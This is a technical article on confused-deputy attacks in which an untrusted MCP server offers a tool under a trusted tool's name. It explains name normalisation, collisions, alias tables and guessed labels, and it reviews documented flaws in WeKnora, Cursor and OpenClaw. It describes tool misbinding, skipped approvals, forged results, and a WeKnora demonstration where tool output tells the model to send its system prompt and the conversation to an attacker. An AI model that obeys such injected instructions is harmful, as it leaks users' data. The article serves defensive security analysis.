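# Confused-deputy attacks through tool names: when an untrusted server offers a tool under a trusted name

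## Tools, servers and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling other software, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or pay a bill. The functions it can call are its tools, and many agents get them from several suppliers, some of which the user trusts far more than others. In a confused-deputy attack through a tool name, an untrusted supplier offers a tool under a name that the agent's software already associates with a trusted tool. Because the software relies on the name to identify the tool, it gives the untrusted tool permissions, calls or data meant for the trusted one.

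The phrase "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler in the 1970s. It describes a program that a less trusted party leads into using the program's authority for that party's own ends.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could specify a file to receive debugging output.

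The compiler had another job. It collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT, a name built into its code. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory. The company's billing records sat in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. The accident then took four steps:

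1. A customer came to know the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write there. Because of the licence, it did.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records and destroyed them.

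The customer had no right to write to (SYSX)BILL and never needed one. The customer supplied a name, and the compiler supplied the right.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the output code was older than that directory name, and somebody with proper access might want a file there. Refusing (SYSX)BILL by name would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff later granted the licence for the statistics.

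Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability token, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants the right to use it.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, named the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. The Unix function for opening a file works this way, because the calling program gives a filename and presents no credential. Under ambient authority, a program that has the right to act on something only needs to name it.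 The operating system at Tymshare correctly checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but what mattered was whether the person who chose the file could.

This is tolerable in a program that works for one party with one set of rights, but it causes problems in deputies, which Miller and colleagues define as programs that must manage authorities from several sources.

### How an agent gets its tools

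An agent connected to half a dozen suppliers fits that definition well. Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside software. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026).

The protocol has two main parties. The host is the application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code; it runs the model and carries out the calls the model asks for. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's own machine or across the internet, and whoever operates it is the provider. For each server the host creates a separate client, a connector that talks to that server and no other. The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out how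 a tool gets from a server to the model and back:

1. The host asks each server for its tools with a tools/list request, and each server returns a list of definitions.
2. The host combines the lists into a "unified tool registry" and makes it available to the model.
3. The model reads the user's request alongside the definitions and produces a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments.
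4. The host intercepts the call, routes it to a server and sends that server a tools/call request.
5. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the host passes to the model.

In the fourth step, the host has to choose a server before it sends the tools/call request. Apart from housekeeping data, the request contains only a tool name and arguments. It doesn't need a field for the server because the host sends it over a connection to a single server. If the model has produced only a bare tool name, the host has little else to base that choice on.

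In an earlier edition of the Model Context Protocol overview, one fragment of sample code appends every server's tools to a single list. Another passes the tool name in the model's call to a function, find_mcp_session_for_tool, which looks up the matching connection from that name alone. The code is a teaching sketch, and developers can keep a fuller record, but lookup by name is also common in working software. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public source code of the agent frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex and found that both look up the tool to run in a table keyed by name.

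In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host also enforces security policy and consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions. Servers are not supposed to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and the host must keep them apart. If the host mistakes one server's tool for another's, nothing later in the protocol will catch the error.

What the host knows about a tool comes mostly from the tool definition, and the provider writes all of it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs them, a definition includes:

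- a name;
- a description of what the tool does;
- an input schema, which is a machine-readable account of the arguments the tool accepts;
- optional extras, among them a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That rule helps only if the host has tracked which server sent each annotation. The host cannot identify the server from a tool's name, because MCP expects tool names to be unique only within one server. It cannot rely on the name a server gives itself either. The Python SDK reference, Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, describes a server's stated identity as "self-reported and unverified" and rules out using it for security.

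Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, put the gap in symbols. For a tool *t*, the visible attributes are

attr(*t*) = {*n*(*t*), *d*(*t*), *σ*(*t*), *m*(*t*)},

that is, its name, description, input schema and other metadata. A host that also holds a verified provider identity *p*(*t*) has a fifth attribute to work with. Two tools can agree on the first four and differ only in *p*, and a host that does not record *p* cannot tell them apart.

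### Ledger and quickcharts

In a hypothetical example, an office worker uses an agent whose host connects to two servers. The worker's company runs the first, ledger, whose read_invoice tool takes an invoice number and returns the invoice from the company's accounts. A third party runs the second, quickcharts, which the worker installed to draw graphs.

The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Approving every lookup is tedious, though, and hosts offer ways to skip it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had an "Always Allow" option when a security researcher examined it for Embrace The Red's *MCP*. The worker has used a similar option for read_invoice, which now runs without a prompt. Calls to quickcharts still need the worker's approval.

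The provider of quickcharts now adds its own tool called read_invoice, or a close variant such as read-invoice. The new tool copies ledger's description and accepts an invoice number. The worker asks the agent what the company owes on invoice 1182, and the model produces a call to read_invoice with the argument 1182.

Suppose the host matches that call to quickcharts. No prompt appears, because the host stored the worker's approval under the tool's name. The third party receives the invoice number and any other fields in its schema that the model fills in, perhaps the supplier's name and bank details. It can then return a forged invoice with a different account to pay, and the model will report this to the worker as the company's record. This is a misbinding, in which one provider's tool carries out a request meant for another provider's tool.

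The host can also apply the wrong permission to a correctly routed call. Suppose the model selects the quickcharts tool and the host sends the call to quickcharts. If the host then looks up permissions by name, the tool still runs under the approval that the worker gave to ledger. Fixing the routing would not prevent this.

### Who holds what

The deputy in this example is the host together with the model. The model chooses a tool name and fills in the arguments. The host holds open connections to every server, any credentials they need, the worker's standing approvals and the text of the conversation, all of which an attacker wants.

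The attacker holds much less. In the threat model of Anbiaee and colleagues, it operates one more server that the same host can see, and controls only that server's tool definitions and the code behind them. It does not compromise the host, the model, the legitimate server or the network. Someone must first connect the attacker's server to the host, but this is a mild requirement if the server also does something useful, such as drawing good charts. The attacker must also know which name to use. Quickcharts should not be able to see ledger's tool list, but a name like read_invoice is easy to guess, and anyone can look up the tool names of a publicly available server.

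This closely resembles the Tymshare case, since in both a party without a right causes it to take effect by choosing a name. But Hardy's customer gave the true name of somebody else's file, and (SYSX)BILL referred to only one file. The provider of quickcharts puts somebody else's name on its own tool, so the host can mistake which tool the name refers to as well as whose authority applies.

Agents add complications that the compiler did not have. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three. First, the decision depends on the prompt and partly on chance. Second, the chain of authority runs through people, operators, software and sub-agents. Third, the hostile request arrives inside content, such as an email or a tool's response, whereas the compiler received an explicit command. For ledger and quickcharts, chance means that the same question could lead the model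 to one tool today and the other tomorrow.

Mellafe Zuvic locates the confusion in the software around the model. In this account, a runtime becomes a confused deputy when it checks only that the tool name exists and that the arguments fit the schema. The copied read_invoice would pass both checks. But Mellafe Zuvic assumes an adversary that controls text the model reads but no code, and places every tool inside the trusted boundary. The provider of quickcharts runs its own code behind a tool, so it does not need to plant text in an email or a web page.

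Writers on agents also use "confused deputy" for cases where the user lacks permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them, because the agent can read a personnel database that the employee cannot. In the ledger and quickcharts case, the worker is allowed to see the invoice, and the party that gains is a tool supplier.

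The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* applies the term "confused deputy" to the misuse of login tokens and consent between servers. For example, an attacker can exploit a proxy server and a leftover consent cookie to access an outside service in the user's name. Hidden instructions in tool descriptions are also a separate attack. They work because hosts place descriptions in the model's prompt, as Embrace The Red demonstrated, whereas the copied read_invoice can have an entirely harmless description.

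## How a normalised name comes to carry trust

The worker approved one tool, ledger's read_invoice, and the host applied that approval to the quickcharts tool as well. This happens because the host normalises tool names through a chain of small conversions, which developers add for good reasons. It rewrites names from different servers into a common form or maps them to a common label, then attaches permissions to the result.

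### From definition to permission

Three functions describe the chain. Let *s* be a server and *n* the name that the server gives to one of its tools.

- *N*(*s*, *n*) = *k*. Normalisation turns the server and the name into a key, the string under which the host stores the tool.
- *C*(*k*) = *l*. The host maps the key to a capability label, its own category for what the tool does, such as "read invoices".
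- *P*(*l*) is the set of permissions that go with the label, such as running without a prompt.

A tool therefore receives the permissions *P*(*C*(*N*(*s*, *n*))). Suppose that *N* ignores the server, turns capitals into small letters and replaces hyphens with underscores, and that quickcharts names its tool Read-Invoice:

| Stage | ledger's tool | quickcharts' tool |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the definition | read_invoice | Read-Invoice |
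| Key, from *N* | read_invoice | read_invoice |
| Label, from *C* | read invoices | read invoices |
| Permission, from *P* | run without a prompt | run without a prompt |

If *N*(*s*₁, *n*₁) = *N*(*s*₂, *n*₂), both tools get the same permissions whatever *C* and *P* are, because neither function takes the server as an input. An administrator could write stricter rules into *P*, but they would apply to both tools equally.

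The host also uses the key for routing, looking up the server and the tool's original name, which it needs for the tools/call request. A table with one entry per key can hold only one of the two tools. In Zeph, an open-source agent, the tool registered first receives all the calls, and any later tool with the same key is unreachable, even if it comes from a more trusted server. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the tool registered last overwrites the earlier one when two servers share both an alias in the user's settings and a tool name. Under either rule, the order of registration can decide which server receives the invoice number.

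Gemini CLI normally keeps the server's name in the key, using the pattern mcp_{server}_{tool}, so the two tools become mcp_ledger_read_invoice and mcp_quickcharts_read_invoice. It records which server each key belongs to and sends that server the tool's original name. Calls therefore reach the right server, and the two tools' permissions can stay separate.

Tools with the same name on different servers can still share a permission if somebody writes a rule that ignores the server. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* describes rules that attach an outcome (allow, deny or ask the user) to tool names, which may contain wildcards. The pattern `mcp_*_read_invoice` matches that tool name on every server. If a worker allows this pattern because they want to stop the prompts for ledger, they also allow the quickcharts tool. The developers recommend putting the server's name in a separate field, which avoids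 this. A host therefore has to keep the server in *N* and also use the server when granting permissions.

### Why hosts rewrite names

Hosts normalise tool names partly because model interfaces accept fewer names than servers may use. The Model Context Protocol's tools specification recommends names of up to 128 characters, made of English letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, and gives admin.tools.list as a valid example. Anthropic's *Define tools*, which sets the rules for Claude, does not allow dots, so that name would fail. The reference page for OpenAI's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionCreateParams.Function*, also disallows dots and limits names to 64 characters. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* allows dots but has the same 64-character limit. A host that works with all three has to keep every tool name, including any server prefix, within 64 characters and free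 of dots.

Developers have run into these limits. In the forum thread *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, one reported that OpenAI's interface had rejected an MCP server's tool because the tool's name had 66 characters. In *Multiple STDIO servers cause Regex error*, Lizzergas described two local servers that each worked alone in the Claude client but together produced an error about an invalid tool name. A host can avoid such failures by rewriting names before sending them to the model.

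Models also get names wrong. According to comments in *tool_normalize.rs*, a file from Koda, an agent written in Rust, models sometimes write list or list_files for a tool named List. *ToolRLA* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, reports that about 8% of a model's tool calls were "hallucinated" after initial training. Further training and two other measures brought this below 1%. In one of those measures, when a name isn't in the registry, the software returns an error with a list of valid names and the model tries again, so the software doesn't have to guess what the model meant.

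The third reason is that an administrator can write policy rules for a dozen labels much more easily than for thousands of tools. *AIRGuard* (2026), a proposed system for checking agents' actions, maps each call to a "normalized capability" from a fixed vocabulary, so that a single policy covers equivalent operations under different names. Along with this label, it records the object the call acts on, the expected effect, and the material that led the agent to propose the call.

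GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, lacked such a mapping. Its agents could reach 20 capabilities through both an internal catalogue and GitLab's own MCP server. Eleven had the same basic name in both places and nine had different names, but the MCP route also added a prefix, so the permission lists never matched. If an administrator denied get_work_item_notes, the agent could still use the same capability as gitlab_get_workitem_notes. GitLab's developers wrote a change that applies one rule to both names.

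If a host treats equivalent tools as different, a ban on one can fail to cover another. Developers can add normalisation to prevent this, but it can also make the host treat different tools as equivalent, so that an approval for one applies to the other.

### Replaced characters and letter case

The simplest false match comes from replacing characters that a model's interface does not accept. Zeph replaces every character except English letters, digits, underscores and hyphens with an underscore, so read.invoice, read/invoice and "read invoice" all become read_invoice.

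The effect is stronger outside English. Each Chinese character becomes one underscore, so any two Chinese names of the same length become identical. Zeph puts the server's identifier in front of the tool name, which would distinguish ledger from quickcharts. But it converts the identifier in the same way, so two servers with Chinese identifiers of equal length would get the same prefix.

Letter case causes the same problem. The Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts treat tool names as case-sensitive, so getUser and getuser are different tools. A host that lowercases names before looking them up will treat them as the same tool.

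Shortening can also make different names identical. Zeph cuts its combined names at 128 characters. In one of its tests, the server identifier and the tool name are 100 characters each, so only the first 27 characters of the tool name are kept. Gemini CLI removes the middle of names longer than 63 characters, so two long names that differ only in the middle can end up the same.

### Ambiguous joining

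A host can keep the server in the key and still produce a collision, meaning that two different tools end up with the same key. This happens when the character that joins the server's name to the tool's name can also appear inside either of them. Suppose the host uses

*N*(*s*, *n*) = *s* + "_" + *n*.

In an example from the comments in Zeph's code, a server a.b with a tool c and a server a with a tool b_c both produce the name a_b_c.

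Two servers can collide in this way only if one server's converted name, followed by an underscore, forms the start of the other's. Ledger and quickcharts therefore can't collide in this way. But suppose the company had called its server acme_ledger and the worker added a third party's server under the name acme. The third party could name its tool ledger_read_invoice, and both tools would have the key acme_ledger_read_invoice. The attacker needs the server to have the right name, and the user normally chooses that name in the host's settings. A user who copies it from the provider's installation instructions lets the provider choose it.

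Zeph includes a function that finds these collisions and reports the trust level of both servers. The function itself does not change which tool receives the calls.

Splitting a key back into its parts can also fail. *fix(mcp): use longest-prefix matching in parseMcpToolName for server names with underscores* (bisma-nawaz, 2026) describes such a fault in Gemini CLI. The code treated the text between the mcp_ prefix and the next underscore as the server's name, so it read mcp_my_server_my_tool as a tool called server_my_tool on a server called my, when the real server was my_server. A rule for my_server could fail to match, and a rule for a different server called my could match instead. bisma-nawaz proposed comparing the key with the names of known servers, longest first. Gemini CLI's documentation tells users to avoid underscores in server names, because security policies can otherwise "fail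 silently".

Honest developers may rarely cause name collisions. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) took 369 tools from five sources, including LangChain and MCP servers, and converted their names by fixed rules. None collided, even after a second conversion removed the categories that separated them, because many names already had a descriptive prefix, as in slack_post_message. However, the MCP specification gives an example in which two servers both offer a tool called search. The lack of collisions in the sample is also weak evidence about attacks, since an attacker chooses a name in order to collide.

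### Alias tables

An alias table maps each tool's alternative names to one official name. Koda's table for its 22 built-in tools maps create_file to Write, run_command to Bash and curl to WebFetch. Koda converts the name once, right after the model's response arrives, so the code that requests approval and the code that runs the tool receive only the official name.

Koda's developers left names such as search, execute and fetch out of the table because each could refer to several tools. They preferred an "Unknown tool" error to sending a call to the wrong tool. But they could judge ambiguity only among Koda's own tools. The name create_file is clear among those, but an outside server may also offer a create_file tool. If a host looked up that server's tool name in the same table without a prefix, a call meant for the server would go to the built-in Write tool and use its permissions. The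 Koda file deals only with built-in tools, so this is a risk of the method, not a known fault in Koda.

GitLab uses aliases because its tools change names. According to GitLab's bug report *MCP server*, gitlab_search became search, and gitlab_merge_request_search became list_merge_requests. Saved agents that used the old names lost those tools without any error. The fix, GitLab's *Map stored agent tool aliases to canonical names*, converts each stored name to the current one before checking whether the tool is available. It leaves built-in tool names unchanged so that an alias from the MCP server cannot replace a built-in tool. The rollout plan, GitLab's *[FF] mcp_tool_alias_resolution*, still lists the risk that a wrong conversion gives an agent the wrong tool.

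These aliases also carry permissions. GitLab automatically approves the aliases of a read-only tool. When its developers declared three more aliases, the list of approved names in one configuration grew from 30 to 33. This gave nobody new access, because each new name referred to a tool that GitLab had already approved. The developers declined to make get_job an alias of get_job_logs, because get_job returns general information about a job as well as its logs, and a ban on reading logs would have blocked ordinary lookups too.

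GitLab controls both the tools and the aliases in these cases, and its developers can check that two names mean the same thing. The same mechanism would be dangerous if an outside provider could declare that its tool was an alias of a trusted one.

Even when aliases are trusted, every part of the host has to apply them consistently. SandyTao520 (2026), in *feat(core): implement tool name aliasing for backward compatibility*, added aliases to Gemini CLI so that old policies, including "Always Allow" choices stored by tool name, would still apply after a tool was renamed. An automated review of the proposal found that a call to the shell tool through an alias would skip the security checks specific to shell commands, because the code found the right tool under its old name but did not convert the name before deciding which checks to run.

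### Labels guessed from words

The previous three methods create false matches between names. A host can also keep every name distinct and assign the wrong label. Zeph guesses labels from words in a tool's name when the person running it has not set them by hand. Its function infer_security_meta looks for certain strings:

- "shell", "bash" or "exec" gives the label for shell commands and a high sensitivity level;
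- "write", "delete", "move" or "copy" gives the label for changing files and a medium level;
- "read" or "cat", together with a word such as "file" or "folder", gives the label for reading files and a low level;
- a name that matches none of its rules gets no capability label and a low level.

Both versions of read_invoice fall into the last group. The name contains "read" but none of the words for files, and the function does not check the server, the description or the schema.

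Zeph allows tools with a high sensitivity level only on trusted servers, so it would block a tool called exec_command from an untrusted provider. If the provider names the same code tidy_up, Zeph assigns it a low level and the restriction no longer applies. Conversely, a harmless tool called executive_summary gets the label for shell commands because its name contains "exec". The developers kept the list of words used to assign labels narrow to reduce such errors. Labels set by hand take priority, but without them the provider effectively chooses a tool's label by choosing its name.

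### What a schema guarantees

A host might try to confirm a match by comparing input schemas. The schema for ledger's read_invoice could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_number": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["invoice_number"]
}
```

The schema requires each call to include an invoice number as text, so the host can reject a call that lacks one. It does not establish what the code will do with the number, who runs that code, or whether the provider will store the number or pass it on.

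Other fields in the definition rarely fill these gaps. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP server projects on GitHub, chosen from search results ranked by popularity. They counted how many tools used each field:

| Field | Tools that use it | Share |
|---|---|---|
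| name | 1,856 | 100% |
| description | 1,856 | 100% |
| inputSchema | 1,856 | 100% |
| annotations | 325 | 17.5% |
| execution | 322 | 17.3% |
| outputSchema | 234 | 12.6% |
| title | 160 | 8.6% |
| icons | 0 | 0% |

None of these fields proves who the provider is. The descriptions offer little security information either, since 65% state only the tool's basic function and 7% mention security restrictions or how to prevent misuse. Shi and colleagues point out that the model receives only this metadata and never the code behind the tool.

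Annotations are meant to describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it is read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world. But an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When developers first discussed annotations, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The developers settled on calling every annotation a hint. If a tool has no annotations, the specification's default is to assume that it may change things and do damage, though clients vary in how strictly they follow this.

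A host's own rules can undo that caution. Gemini CLI lets a rule match tools by their annotations. If a user allows every tool marked read-only without limiting the rule to a particular server, any connected server can get its tools allowed by marking them read-only.

If quickcharts copies ledger's schema exactly, calls to both tools pass validation, even though ledger's code looks up invoice 1182 and quickcharts' code saves the number and returns a forged invoice. If ledger also publishes an output schema, the attacker can copy that too and return the forgery in the correct format. The two tools' schemas would also have the same cryptographic hash.

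A matching schema helps the attacker because the wrong tool must accept the call to run. Anbiaee and colleagues built their experiment around this point, testing attacker tools with both compatible and incompatible schemas. If a host also treats matching schemas as evidence that two tools are the same, copying the trusted tool's schema helps the attacker's tool pass as the trusted one.

### Four separate harms

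The quickcharts attack causes four kinds of harm, which can occur separately and call for different defences.

Misbinding occurs when a call goes to the wrong server, and it can happen without an attacker. If two honest servers both offer a search tool and the host keeps only one, the worker may search the wrong collection of documents. Anbiaee and colleagues count a violation whenever the client selects the attacker's tool, whatever data or permissions are involved.

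The host can also grant permission to the wrong tool, even when it routes the call correctly. If the tool only reads invoices, the only effect may be a skipped permission prompt. The mistake matters more if the label also covers payments or changes to files.

A tool call can send its arguments to the wrong party. The attacker has the invoice number as soon as the tools/call request arrives, even if its tool then returns an error, and nothing the host does with the response can undo that. In some cases, network equipment along the way can read the number too, because the Model Context Protocol lets a server mark simple parameters in its schema so that clients using one type of connection copy them into HTTP headers. The specification advises developers against marking sensitive data, but an untrusted provider can ignore that advice.

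Finally, the worker can believe a false result and pay the forged invoice. The attacker's tool can cause this harm without access to the company's files or permission to change anything. Even if the host ran the tool in complete isolation, the forged bank details would still reach the worker.

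## Documented failures in WeKnora, Cursor and OpenClaw

Since 2025, users and security researchers have documented faults of this kind in three products. WeKnora could let an untrusted server's tool replace a trusted one in its table of tools. Cursor sent calls to the wrong server even when the model had chosen the right one. OpenClaw ran some tools without the required approval or policy check.

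### WeKnora's overwritten entries

WeKnora is Tencent's framework for searching and analysing documents with a language model. In March 2026 the project published a security advisory about a flaw in how it registers MCP tools, CVE-2026-30856. The vulnerability database GCVE reproduces the advisory as *GHSA-67Q9-58VJ-32QX* (2026).

WeKnora calls each connected server a service. It builds a tool's key from the service's name *s* and the tool's name *n*:

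*N*(*s*, *n*) = "mcp_" + *c*(*s*) + "_" + *c*(*n*)

Here *c* is sanitizeName, a function that cleans up each name. WeKnora relies on this key to identify a single tool. If the table already holds a tool under the same key, the new tool replaces it without a warning.

WeKnora loads its services from newest to oldest, and each tool overwrites any earlier one with the same name, so the oldest service's tool stays in the table. If a user adds an attacker's service after the trusted one, the trusted tool overwrites the attacker's. In the advisory's scenario, the attacker gets around this by persuading the user to delete the trusted service, add the attacker's, and then re-add the trusted one.

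### Which names collide in WeKnora

The advisory's example involves Tavily, a web search service. The attacker's server offers a tool called tavily_extract, which is supposed to replace the extract tool of a service called tavily. The extract tool's key is mcp_tavily_extract.

However, WeKnora also puts the name of the attacker's service in the key. If the user registered that service as `analytics`, its tool gets the key `mcp_analytics_tavily_extract` and overwrites nothing. A tool called `tavily_extract` can't get the key `mcp_tavily_extract` under any service name, because the key always has at least two underscores between `mcp` and the tool's name.

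The example does work if the genuine tool is itself called tavily_extract and both services are called tavily. The table compares four choices by the attacker against both possible targets:

| Attacker's service | Attacker's tool | Resulting key | Replaces extract on tavily? | Replaces tavily_extract on tavily? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| analytics | tavily_extract | mcp_analytics_tavily_extract | no | no |
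| tavily | extract | mcp_tavily_extract | yes | no |
| tavily | tavily_extract | mcp_tavily_tavily_extract | no | yes |
| tavily_tavily | extract | mcp_tavily_tavily_extract | no | yes |

Two tools collide when *c*(*s*₁) + "_" + *c*(*n*₁) is the same text as *c*(*s*₂) + "_" + *c*(*n*₂). Everything before the first underscore comes from the service name, so both cleaned service names must begin with the same word. The attacker can copy both names exactly or move a word between the service name and the tool name, as with the services acme and acme_ledger. Because cleaning replaces some characters, names that were originally different can also match.

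An attacker therefore has to control its own tool names and have somebody register its service under a suitable name, which is plausible if the user believes the service replaces Tavily. The service also has to be older than the genuine one.

### What the WeKnora flaw allowed

Once the attacker's tool holds the key, its server receives the calls meant for the trusted tool. WeKnora also passed tool descriptions and results to the model without filtering them, which the advisory describes as a second weakness. In the published demonstration, one of the attacker's tools returns text directing the model to call tavily_extract. That tool then returns text directing the model to send its system prompt and the conversation to the attacker.

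This part of the attack does not need a collision. Even if the attacker's tavily_extract has its own key, the model can call it and follow the instructions it returns. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of the second weakness than of the overwriting, though judging by the published code, a tool with a matching key would almost certainly replace an earlier one.

Tencent fixed the flaw in version 0.3.0, which changed how the client handles tool names and descriptions. GitHub scored its severity at 5.9 out of 10, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026). GCVE (2026) also lists a score of 7.6 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations rated the possible loss of confidential data as high. Their scores differ because GitHub considered the attack complex and assumed that the attacker needs some privileges, while the national database assumed neither. GitHub's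 assessment fits the name collision better, because the collision depends on conditions on names and loading order, while the injected instructions face fewer obstacles.

### Cursor's misrouted calls

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, put the server's name in front of each tool's name when it gave the model the list of tools. The prefixed names were distinct, but Cursor ignored the server's name when it ran the tool.

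Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested the hosts Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They ran each host with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except Claude Desktop, which supported only Claude Sonnet 4. They repeated every experiment five times for each pairing of host and model. They used OpenAI's logs to compare the tool a model selected with the tool the host ran.

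When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the one first in its list, whichever the model had selected. It was the only host found to have this fault. In one logged run, servers called email-mcp-server and mcp-tools both offered send_email. The model selected mcp_mcp-tools_send_email, but Cursor ran the tool from email-mcp-server.

The reply in that log is labelled "victim-mcp-server", so Cursor misrouted the call to the server that stood for the victim. This is good evidence that Cursor misrouted calls, but it doesn't show an attacker's server receiving one. That would require the attacker's server to come first in Cursor's list. If quickcharts came before ledger, Cursor would send the invoice number to quickcharts even when the model correctly selected ledger's read_invoice.

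Cursor's list followed the order of servers in the user's configuration file, so a user who adds each new server at the end favours the oldest one, much as WeKnora does. This makes an attack harder for a newly installed server. But an older server can add a tool later, because hosts fetch tool definitions again when they restart. Li and Gao found that the hosts did not validate the definitions they fetched.

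Honest servers could also trigger the fault. In public registries, Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, five of which included instructions for the model to call another tool. For example, one server's list_emails tool referred the model to mark_email_as_handled. In Cursor, such a call could go to a different server that had a tool of the same name.

### What Cursor's users saw

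Users had reported the problem on Cursor's forum before Li and Gao published their study. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user of version 0.48.2 tried to read a note from Obsidian. Cursor called GitHub's get_file_contents instead, which failed because it requires the name of a repository's owner. Users in *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly* had similar trouble with GitHub and the project tracker Jira, which both offered create_issue.

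A contributor to *Support for multiple instances of the same MCP* (2025) concluded that Cursor must be routing calls by tool name alone. Another contributor had found that Claude Desktop worked with the same setup. *MCP Server Tool Collision* describes a conflict between two database services, Airtable and Supabase, that each had a tool named list_tables. Cursor checked a call to Airtable against Supabase's schema and rejected an argument that Airtable requires.

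Different schemas at least made the mistake visible, since the wrong tool rejected the call. People who ran two copies of the same server had no such protection:

- In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user was running root-level commands, which have full control of a machine, on several machines. Calls for one machine went to another that appeared earlier in the configuration file.
- In *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name When Multiple Servers Expose Same Tool*, a user had connected two accounts at Snowflake, a data storage service. A query asking for the current account returned the same answer through both connections. The servers were called snowflake_nonphi and snowflake_deid, which suggests that the user was trying to keep sets of health data apart.
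- In *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system*, a developer of business software had connected a separate server for each customer. Cursor read data and performed actions for only one of them.

Cursor's interface could also hide the error. The user thread *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools* reports that the chat named the intended server while the command ran on another. A person who checked the server's name before approving the call would still have approved a call to the wrong server.

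Cursor classed the fault as a functional issue when Li and Gao reported it, although a staff member on the forum called it critical. Staff suggested running one server at a time or renaming the tools so no two shared a name. Renaming worked for at least one user, but it requires access to the server's code, and an attacker would copy the new name.

### Whether Cursor has fixed the fault

Cursor fixed the fault for local servers, which run on the user's own machine, in January 2026. The evidence for remote servers is less encouraging:

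- Version 2.3.21, built on 2 January, routed calls correctly for users who tested it. Staff later identified it as the version with the fix.
- The developer with a server for each customer still had the problem in version 2.3.34, built on 10 January. Staff replied that all the confirmations had come from people with local servers, whereas this developer's servers were remote.
- Another user reported misrouted calls in version 2.3.41, built on 16 January. Staff said that version 2.4 should fix them.
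- In *Multiple HTTP MCP servers in one project*, a user of version 2.6.21, built on 21 March, had connected two remote databases, but the agent could use only one. Staff referred to an earlier "partial fix" that users had confirmed only for local servers.

The fault in version 2.6.21 was different and less dangerous. Cursor failed to register one of the servers, and renaming the tools made no difference. A call to that server failed with an error that the server did not exist, rather than going to the other database.

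Nobody in these threads confirmed that routing between remote servers works. Cursor also became Grok Build at the end of November 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that the product kept its agent harness, the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, described a rebuilt agent architecture. The 2025 tests are therefore a poor guide to how Grok Build routes calls, and somebody would need to repeat them.

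### OpenClaw's automatic approvals

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its first fault involved the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), not MCP. ACP connects an agent to the application a person uses to work with it, such as a code editor. Before running a tool, the agent can request permission from this application, called the client. The client may pass the request to the person or answer it automatically.

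OpenClaw's ACP client answered automatically when a call appeared only to read something. According to GCVE's *GHSA-7JX5-9FJG-HP4M* (2026), it relied on two pieces of information to decide this:

- The tool's name. A tool from outside OpenClaw's core set could qualify if its name resembled that of a read operation.
- A field called kind, which states what type of operation the call performs. The client accepted the value that came with the request.

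The sender of the request could set both. The flaw again combines guessing labels from words with trusting a tool's description of itself. Any name that looked like a read operation would work, so the attacker did not have to copy an existing tool or create a name collision.

The flaw, also numbered CVE-2026-32898, let a malicious call skip the approval prompts for read operations. The client also didn't strictly limit reads to the current working directory, so an automatic approval could cover files elsewhere on the computer. As with MCP's annotations, a tool declared as a read could in principle do more than read.

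OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.23. The client now approves a call automatically only if it comes from a known core tool, and it no longer relies on the kind field to grant permission. For reads, it resolves the actual path and checks that the file is inside the working directory. The developers also tightened the rules for valid tool names and added regression tests for false kinds and misleading names.

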